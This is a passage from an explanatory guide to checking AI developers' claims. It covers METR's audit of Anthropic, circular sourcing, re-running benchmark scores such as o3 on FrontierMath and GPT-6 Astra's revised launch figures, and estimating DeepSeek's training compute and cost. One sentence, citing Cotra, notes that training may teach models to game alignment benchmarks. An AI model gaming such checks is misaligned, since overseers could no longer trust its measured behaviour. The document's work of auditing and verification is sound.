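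Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment on 27 November. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose giving the public a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators.

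The table compares three pieces of METR's work. Donors pay METR's costs in all of them, yet the developer's influence varies a great deal.

| Work | Who chose METR | Who could refuse access | Who supplied the data | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models, 2025 | METR itself | Nobody, once the weights were public | METR, from its own tests | METR |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in one internal report | Anthropic had a veto and redaction rights but used neither |
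| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in internal data and interviews that METR analysed | METR, subject to redactions, which Anthropic made |

### Second sources that repeat the first

Circular sourcing occurs when a second source appears to confirm a figure but only copied it from the first. If a newspaper takes a score from a developer's launch post, its article shows that the developer claimed that score. The article adds no evidence that the score is correct, because the newspaper would have printed the same score even if the developer had got it wrong.

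Counting a copied figure as independent confirmation can make an assessor far too confident. Suppose an assessor thinks a figure is equally likely to be true or false, and judges that a competent source would be four times as likely to publish it if it were true than if it were false. One such source raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second, fully independent source raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second source copied the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, so an assessor who counted both would be 94% confident when the evidence supports only 80%.

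Stan's article about publication control appeared on the same day as Reuters's and relies on the same two unnamed people for its main claim. The connection is easy to see because Stan credits Reuters in the headline, so nobody should mistake the two articles for separate confirmations. Other chains of citation are less obvious, particularly when a blog cites a database, the database cites a news story and the news story cites the company.

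In its main finding, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, repeated the estimate. White quoted it in the letter to Byrne and added that Anthropic broadly agreed with the report's conclusions. An assessor who collected all four documents, including METR's report, would still have only one estimate. White's agreement is slightly stronger evidence than the news summaries because Anthropic has the full data and could have disputed the result, but Anthropic also supplied that data.

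METR analysed the data independently, but the data came from Anthropic. METR's estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index of model capabilities. On this index, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tested how much this result depended on the analysis. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Such tests can show that a result depends heavily on the method, but an error in the underlying scores could affect both METR's and Anthropic's conclusions.

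Copies also tend to omit the uncertainty. White's letter, for example, gives "around twice the rate" without the range. To avoid both problems, an assessor can trace each figure to whoever measured it, count one source per measurement, and take the error range from the original.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep but secure access to non-public information. They propose grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell a brief look at one model from a thorough examination of a company. The last column of this table illustrates how far an assessor could go at each level.

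| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 | What an assessor could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly one system and relies heavily on the company's information | The peak of current practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI | The claims about this system held up, provided the company's information was accurate |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers | The company's wider practices also held up, though some facts still rest on its word |
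| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the company's systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible | The findings depend little on the company's word, but deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | The company did not mislead the auditor about anything that mattered to the result |

A company can still mislead its auditor even at AAL-2. An assessor citing almost any audit possible today should therefore include the condition "if the company's information was accurate". METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic resembled an AAL-2 audit in depth of access, but it covered one question, not the company's safety practices as a whole.

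An accurate audit finding may also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers often change their models, surrounding software and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with its assumptions and to expire when one of them no longer holds. An assessment that takes a year to write could easily cite audit findings that have expired.

The proposal has a conflict of interest, since several of its authors work at organisations that already evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations would gain work if developers adopted it. The paper discusses the risks of letting companies pay their auditors and urges research on other ways to fund them. It also recommends an official body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

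### Whether access counts as evidence

Brookings, a Washington think tank, published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* in September 2026, after leading companies had promised to let evaluators into their operations. Brookings asked how to ensure that the results would be useful. The title is clearly right in one sense, because a company that gives evaluators access has not yet passed any test. The stronger claim that access does little to inform the public would need further premises, some of which are better than others.

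Evaluators with access can learn things that a company has not published, as METR's work shows. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which the company was less certain, according to Brinsa. Its best estimate was slightly below two. Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. Readers learned this because Anthropic had let an outsider see the private version.

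There is good evidence for a second premise, that evaluators may not be able to interpret what they see. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Cotra notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but that training may just have taught the models to game them. More documents wouldn't solve that problem. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes, which cited TechCrunch.

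Private evidence can inform people who are not allowed to see it. A patient learns something from a diagnosis even without being able to read the scan, provided the doctor is competent and has no reason to mislead. Likewise, METR's published estimate gives an assessor some reason to think that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, though the reason would be stronger if a second team could analyse the same data. Until Anthropic allows that, nobody else can tell whether the redacted material would move another expert's estimate towards 1.3 or towards 3.

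## Re-running published benchmark scores

Anyone can query a released model, but a fair check of its benchmark score has to repeat the developer's test as closely as possible. A score depends on at least five choices about how to run the test, and changing one can move the score by 20 points or more. Launch posts often omit some of these choices.

### The procedure

The first five steps settle the conditions of the test. An outsider should copy them from the developer wherever the developer has described them.

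1. Fix the checkpoint. Companies sometimes offer different versions of a model under one name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch post from September 2026, the version of its older model GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differs slightly from the one in its programming interface. Names that include a date, such as o4-mini-2025-04-16, avoid the confusion.
2. Fix the test items. OpenAI (2025) tested its o3-mini model on 477 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, because it had validated those tasks on its own systems. An outsider who ran other tasks from the benchmark would be giving the model a slightly different test.
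3. Fix the harness. o3-mini solved 39% of these programming tasks with an open-source harness and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. Limits on length also belong to the harness, since a model that runs out of room gets no credit for a half-finished answer.
4. Fix the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. o3-mini has three levels (low, medium and high), and a score that comes without the level could belong to any of them.
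5. Fix the number of attempts. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Its score was 13% for either run alone and 17% if a problem counted as solved when either run had solved it.
6. Run the test, having decided beforehand what to do about missing answers. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that makes the ARC-AGI series of reasoning puzzles, got answers to only 37 of 100 tasks when it ran OpenAI's o3 at high effort. About 82% of those answers were correct, but if the missing ones counted as wrong, the score would be about 30%. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the foundation explained that it had kept the result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier tasks.
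7. Compute the standard error of each score and test whether chance could explain the gap.

Developers rarely publish all five settings, so an outsider may have to guess the missing ones and try several combinations. If a plausible combination reproduces the published score, the score is probably genuine. If none does, the developer may have used something outsiders do not have, or the score may be wrong, and outsiders cannot tell which by running the benchmark more times.

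### Comparing two scores

If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 10% on 290 questions this comes to √(0.1 × 0.9 / 290), or 1.8 percentage points. To compare two scores, divide the gap between them by their combined standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If the two true scores are equal, z falls outside the range from −2 to 2 only about one time in twenty.

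OpenAI's o3 makes a good worked example. In December 2024 the company announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath. In April 2025 Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released model and got about 10%. Epoch AI used 290 problems, and it thinks OpenAI may have used an older set of 180. On those numbers,

z = (0.252 − 0.10) / √(0.252 × 0.748/180 + 0.10 × 0.90/290) = 0.152 / 0.0368 = 4.1

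Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 27,000 comparisons, so something else caused it.

The figure of 180 is not certain. A score of 45 out of 180 is 25.0% and 46 out of 180 is 25.6%, so no single run on 180 problems could have given 25.2%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used a set of another size. This uncertainty hardly matters here, because z would still be 3.2 if OpenAI had used only 100 problems.

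These formulas treat the two runs as separate samples. If both sides used the same questions and published every answer, a more sensitive test can use only the questions on which the runs disagree. If one run alone solved b questions and the other alone solved c, then z = (b − c) / √(b + c). Suppose one run gets 142 of 200 questions right and the other gets 136, with eight questions solved only by the first run and two only by the second. The first formula gives a z of about 0.7, and the paired formula gives 1.9. Outsiders can therefore detect much smaller differences when a developer publishes individual answers.

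### o3 and o3-mini

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2% of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI published its lower figure on 18 April 2025, within days of o3's release (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). Epoch AI suggested in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page on its testing methods, that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing per question or run a different set of problems.

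The choice of problems cannot fully explain the gap between 10% and 25.2%. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 correct answers. If the 290 included all of the older 180, and all 29 correct answers were among them, o3 would have scored 16% on the older set. Epoch AI has also made ten problems public and left them out of the 290. Even if those ten had belonged to the older set and o3 had solved them all, its score would have reached only 22%.

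The model had also changed. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released was not the model the foundation had tested in December, and indicated that customers could not get the same level of computing. On ARC-AGI-1, the first of the foundation's puzzle sets, the December version had scored 76%, or 88% without limits on computing. The released version scored 53% at medium effort, so its score was lower on a second organisation's benchmark too. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model to be cheaper and more useful, according to Candid.Technology. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had linked the 25% score to aggressive computing settings during the test, according to Dataconomy (2025).

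Epoch AI's settings may also have lowered o3's score. In November 2025 it raised its limit on the length of a model's work tenfold, to a million tokens (words or parts of words), because newer models were increasingly reaching the old limit. That suggests o3 was limited to about 100,000 tokens per problem in April.

The gap is therefore a difference in set-up, mainly in the checkpoint and the computing power, but there was also an omission. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that the December announcement gave two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. The lower score is close to what Epoch AI later measured. Glazer wrote that Epoch AI did not know what the higher one meant, and listed extreme amounts of computing power, tools and majority voting among the possibilities. Nothing suggests that the 25.2% was false, but outsiders cannot confirm it because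 OpenAI never released the December version. An assessor could fairly report that an unreleased version reached 25% with a lot of computing power and that the version on sale reached about 10%.

The gap for o3-mini is harder to explain. OpenAI published its score on 31 January 2025, the day it released the model, so there is less reason to suspect a change of checkpoint. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath at the first attempt with high reasoning effort and a tool for running Python code, but called the numbers provisional. Epoch AI got 11% at high effort. If OpenAI used the 180 problems here too, the difference between the two scores has a z-score of 5.3. The Python tool does not explain the gap, because Epoch AI's standard harness also has one.

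*Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out another difference. OpenAI's score on the hardest of three tiers of problems was more than 28%, close to its score on the whole set, but Epoch AI found that o3-mini did better on the easiest tier than on the other two. A harness that helped most with hard problems or a different mix of problems could explain this. Epoch AI wrote that it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods, and Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public could not get the higher performance from the model. This is most likely another set-up difference, but nobody outside OpenAI has identified the cause.

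### OpenAI's stake in the benchmark

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50, then still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Under their agreement, Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

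A developer that has the answers to a test could train a model on them, or do something subtler, such as choosing between versions of a model by their scores on the test. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material for training. At the time, Glazer believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

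Withheld problems can reveal an unfair advantage, because a model that benefited from its developer's access should do better on the problems the developer has seen. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch AI added in 2025. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved three of those 28 (11%) and five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen (25%), the opposite of what cheating would produce. However, eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the result is for GPT-5 Pro, not o3.

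Epoch AI's finding on o3 is more credible because it embarrassed OpenAI, which had funded Epoch AI's benchmark. The funding is a better reason to doubt OpenAI's score than Epoch AI's.

### Llama 4

Also in 2025, Meta promoted a leaderboard result for Llama 4 that came from an experimental version of the model, not the one it released to developers. Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted the model's scores in this way. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini's 2026 *Fortune* article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

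Using a different checkpoint is a difference in set-up, and an outsider who tested the released model could have found a gap in scores without learning anything about Meta's motives. Meta also omitted relevant information if readers could not tell which version had produced the score, and it would have misstated the result if it had presented the score as the released model's own. LeCun's admission is the only evidence here about intent, and it deserves more weight than the denial because he had held a senior post at the company. But "fudged" could describe several kinds of conduct, and it does not show that any particular number was false.

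### FrontierMath since 2025

The o3 figures are no longer a current measure of what AI can do. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the current version.

The benchmark has changed too. Epoch AI had checked a random sample of problems and found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. In June it released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. The rise from 25% to 97.6% is therefore not progress on a single test. Some of the problems that o3 failed in 2025 may have been impossible to get right, but such errors would affect both OpenAI's run and Epoch AI's, and probably do not explain the gap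 between them.

Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a newer test that avoids part of this trouble. It consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, can verify the result. Because nobody had solved the problems, no answer key existed for a developer to obtain or a grader to get wrong. The test still depends on someone translating each problem correctly into Lean.

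### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it and reposted it later that afternoon. Forlini compared dated snapshots of the post from a web archive and found that several scores had changed. Some changed again over the following day. The last column of this table comes from a later version of the post. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 are Anthropic models.

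| Model and test | First figure | Changed to | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal version of ExploitBench (hacking) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
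| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Astra, ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 98.6%, in a draft for journalists | 99.9% | 99.9% |

OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact checkpoint, harness and run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its "best estimate of available model performance". Its explanation for withdrawing the post changed twice. It first blamed a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage, and finally said that it could not disclose the reason but that the reason was unrelated to the scores.

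Fable 5.1's score on the 41 problems in Tier 4 went from 36 correct answers to 32, then to 34 and back to 36. Two separate runs could easily differ by four problems by chance (z is about 1.2). But companies usually copy rivals' scores from public leaderboards. If OpenAI did so here, there was no new run, and it may have switched between published figures for different settings. The changes mattered to readers because, for a few hours, Astra appeared to lead Fable 5.1 by 20 points instead of ten.

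OpenAI's stated reason for reconsidering Sol's 11.5% on the hacking test was that the result came from a level of reasoning effort customers could not buy. This was also a set-up difference, and it had made Astra's lead over Sol look smaller.

The hallucination rate is impossible to classify. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that Astra's system card had "barely any details about the evaluation" and did not give the number of test items. Whether a fall from 4.2% to 2% could be noise depends on that number. Across two runs, chance is a reasonable explanation with 200 items in each run (z = 1.3) but an unlikely one with 1,000 (z = 2.8).

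Reuel and Hardy also described "benchmaxxing", the practice of re-running tests under different conditions to get higher scores. OpenAI openly picks the best of several results, as its post states that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". But the corrections to HealthBench Professional helped Anthropic's models, and OpenAI later reversed the changes that had most favoured its own, so the launch-day changes do not look like a consistent attempt to favour Astra. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

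Archived copies are good evidence of what a page contained at a particular minute because a third party made them at the time, but they leave gaps. The hallucination rate was 4.2% in a copy from 3:11 p.m. and 2% in one from 5:20 p.m., and the archive cannot show exactly when or why it changed. The archive also has no record of the 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which appeared only in a draft that OpenAI had sent to journalists. An assessor who takes a score from a launch post should save a copy the same day and cite it with the date and time.

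### One model, two harnesses

The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 scores is better than snapshots because ARC Prize, which makes the test, ran it itself. Models have to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness that uses features OpenAI designed.

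With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so Astra can build on its earlier work. With the standard harness, scores rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning effort setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the second, scores were between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. The maximum setting gave 98.6%, the figure in OpenAI's draft, and the high setting gave 99.9%, the figure in the published post. OpenAI may therefore have just replaced one real result with a better one.

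An outside organisation has reproduced OpenAI's score, and the 37-point gap comes entirely from the difference in set-up. OpenAI told *Fortune* that "things like harness, reasoning level and other factors inform evals". In a footnote to its post, the company wrote that its harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance, and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. That is a fair defence of 99.9% as a measure of what customers can get from Astra. ARC Prize considers the standard harness better for comparing models from different companies, and now plans to publish both results.

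The comparison with other models is more doubtful. OpenAI's table sets Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, but the footnote mentions the special harness only for Astra. A commenter on kibae's discussion-site post *GPT-6 Astra* quoted an OpenAI estimate that Sol would score around 30% with the same harness. The footnote in the later version of OpenAI's post does not include this estimate, so an assessor would want an archived copy before relying on it. The Next Web (2026) repeated the contrast between 99.9% and 7.8%. If Sol took the test with the standard harness, the like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

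Harnesses affect results in research mathematics too. In an October test by First Proof (2026), Astra solved seven of ten problems alone for $36, and nine in an academic team's harness for $1,888. With only ten problems, the difference in scores could partly be luck.

Re-running benchmarks can be expensive. ARC Prize tested Astra at six effort levels with each of two harnesses, and the costs it lists for the twelve runs total about $360,000. Few universities or public bodies could spend that much to check one score for one model, and a cheaper check would have to leave out most of the settings.

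### Mistakes by the checker

An outside evaluator's lower score may also come from its own mistakes. When Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, 21 of the 290 problems failed for technical reasons, and Epoch AI marked them wrong after at least ten retries each. It disclosed this alongside the score of 10%, and a later run had no such failures. In January 2026, it found an error in its grader for one Tier 4 problem. Five configurations of OpenAI's models had solved the problem but received no credit, which lowered each one's score by two percentage points.

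Discrepancies can also come from the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems whose wording left some conventions open, and Chandra and colleagues changed the key to accept the models' different choices. An outsider whose key allowed only one convention could mark a sound answer wrong and report a discrepancy caused entirely by that key.

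Astra's 98% score is also inexact. Chandra and colleagues warn that the test may contain other ambiguities, and one further problem was hard to convert into a numerical answer. The usual standard error is unreliable for scores this close to 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better there, gives a range of about 90% to 99.6% for the true score.

Before reporting a discrepancy, a checker should read the disputed answers. The most suspicious cases are those where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key. Epoch AI found one such case among its public problems, in which several models had correctly answered the question as written but the question contained an error. The checker should also review a sample of the answers marked right, because correcting answers marked wrong can only raise the score.

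## Estimating training compute and cost from outside

Outsiders can repeat a benchmark, but a training run costs millions of dollars, too much to repeat just to check the developer's description, so they have to estimate its size from other facts. They usually measure size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Two formulas calculate training compute from different sets of facts. If a developer publishes both sets, outsiders can check whether they contradict each other.

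### The two formulas

One formula counts the arithmetic that the model and its data require:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are also called weights, and active parameters are those the model uses on any one token. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If the developer goes through the data twice, the total number of operations doubles.

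The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Large runs typically manage 30–50%, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to the methods behind its database of models. One of the guide's examples is iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's 2020 model ImageGPT. OpenAI disclosed that training it took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip working for 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30% and 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 can perform 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and estimated the training compute at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

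| Input | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Anyone can work them out from the released files | Usually secret |
| Training tokens | The developer's word, if it gives a number | Usually secret |
| Chips and time | The developer's word, if it gives a number | Executives' remarks, news reports and evidence about data centres |
| Peak speed | The chip maker's data sheet, once the chip is known | The same |
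| Utilisation | Follows from the other inputs if the developer publishes them all | A guess, usually 30–50% |

Guessing the utilisation adds little error by itself. Assuming 40% when the truth is 30% makes the estimate a third too high. But errors in the inputs multiply. If the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilisation could each be wrong by a factor of two, the estimate could be wrong by up to a factor of eight. If the three errors are independent and each factor of two is a 90% range, the 90% range for the estimate is a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3.

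### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, the following month. The company's stated costs were so low that many people suspected it of hiding the real ones. Epoch AI checked the figures that January. V3 is a good example because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains the inputs for both formulas.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters are in groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek reports 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

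1. Check the parameters. Epoch AI used the configuration file that DeepSeek released with the weights. It lists 58 layers with 256 selectable experts each, and an expert consists of three grids of 2,048 × 7,168 numbers. That makes 58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168, or about 654 billion parameters, which leaves 17 billion for the rest of the model. A token uses eight of the 256 experts in each layer, or about 20 billion parameters, and nearly all of the other 17 billion. The sum agrees with DeepSeek's 37 billion.
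2. Count the operations. DeepSeek reports 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the run needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
3. Count the chip-hours. The company had 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with US export rules. It reports about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 55 days on all 2,048 chips.
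4. Work out the utilisation. Epoch AI took the peak speed of an H800 to be 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. In 2.664 million hours the chips could have performed 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ by that gives about 23%.
5. Work out the cost. DeepSeek adds 119,000 chip-hours for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, the final stage that makes it useful as an assistant. The total is 2.788 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $5.576 million.

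Even at 100% utilisation, the arithmetic in step 2 would take about 610,000 chip-hours, so this check would have ruled out a claim of 500,000. DeepSeek's critics suspected that it had used far more chip-hours than it reported. But ten times as many hours on the same data would mean a utilisation of 2.3%, which is hard to believe of a team that had worked hard to make its software fast. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and concluded that the stated hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

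A utilisation of 23% is below the typical range, and the true figure may have been lower because Epoch AI assumed the slower of two versions of the chip. At the H100's full speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the figure in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres, utilisation would be 17%. A good technical reason for such low utilisation is that a mixture-of-experts model has to send each token's data to whichever chips hold the right experts. Epoch AI calculated that one part of this traffic alone would have taken more than 11 days over the slower of the cluster's two networks, and all of it might have taken longer than the whole training run if DeepSeek had not found ways to reduce it and overlap it with the arithmetic.

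The token count still comes only from DeepSeek, and the released weights do not record it. If DeepSeek had really used twice as many tokens and twice as many chip-hours, utilisation would still come out at 23%, so the check cannot detect a developer that understates both by the same factor.

There is some indirect evidence about the number of tokens. Epoch AI found that 14.8 trillion was in line with other models of V3's size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated 13.4 trillion, using a rule of thumb that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of computing. Its formulas give 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours for the run, close to DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million chip-hours. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is lower than DeepSeek's almost entirely because it used a lower price per hour. However, the rule gives an efficient number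 of tokens, which a company need not have used.

Sceptics also argued that V3's compute figure looked too small because Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and did considerably worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI replied that Llama 3 lacked several of V3's design improvements. That seems right, since DeepSeek had published the improvements and anyone could inspect them in the weights. An assessor can therefore call the V3 figures consistent and plausible, but should attribute the token count and chip-hours to DeepSeek.

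### $5.6 million and $1.6 billion

Within days of R1's release, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. They called the $6 million headline figure wrong. Their server estimate is nearly 290 times DeepSeek's own figure of $5.576 million.

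The gap comes from a difference in scope. DeepSeek's figure covers one model's official training and prices the chips as if the company had rented them. It excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments", according to the technical report (an ablation removes or changes one part of a design to see what it contributed). Patel and colleagues counted all the servers available to DeepSeek and to High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from. The two companies use those servers for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

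A rough calculation suggests that the two sources' figures are compatible. Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips, so $1.6 billion works out at $32,000 per chip, and the 2,048 chips behind V3 would have cost about $66 million. If servers last four years and the $944 million also covers four years, the share of both costs for using 2,048 chips for 55 days is about $4 million, compared with DeepSeek's figure of $5.3 million for the same stage.

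DeepSeek's number is the better sourced of the two, within its narrow scope. The company published the chip-hours, labelled the $2 hourly price as an assumption and listed what it had left out. That price is close to the $1.90 to $2.20 that Epoch AI later used for an H100. But DeepSeek did not pay the $5.576 million to anyone, because it mostly runs its own data centres, according to Patel and colleagues.

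The evidence for $1.6 billion is harder to examine. Patel and colleagues introduce the chip count with "We believe" and refer readers to a commercial model for the details. They identify about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Beyond those, they mention only orders for many more of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. They were more confident that DeepSeek had spent well above $500 million on hardware over its history. Little evidence has emerged since to settle the count. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese media reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had talked to investors about relying on Nvidia chips, but the source was a transcript that Bloomberg had not verified.

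Neither $5.6 million nor $1.6 billion is an accurate figure for the cost of developing V3. Most readers probably want to know what DeepSeek spent on the research, failed experiments and staff that led to the model, but nobody outside the company has a good estimate.

### R1

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 did not give the cost of turning V3 into a reasoning model. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek left this out because the figure would show that it had more chips than it had disclosed. Epoch AI tried to estimate the cost.

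Most of the extra training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. Epoch AI took the number of training steps (8,000) and the average answer length (4,000 tokens) from charts in the paper. It assumed the same number of questions per step and answers per question as in an earlier DeepSeek project. It also used eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, because V3's design requires unusually many operations to generate text. These figures gave about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or $1 million, for the first phase. Later phases might have added to this, but the numbers from the earlier project might have been too high, so Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for all the extra training and said it was about equally likely to be too high or too low.

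In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised version of DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with a cost table. The table gives a total of 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed $2 an hour.

| | Epoch AI's estimate, January 2025 | DeepSeek's figures, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps, first phase | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
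| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Cost of first phase | About $1 million | $202,000 |
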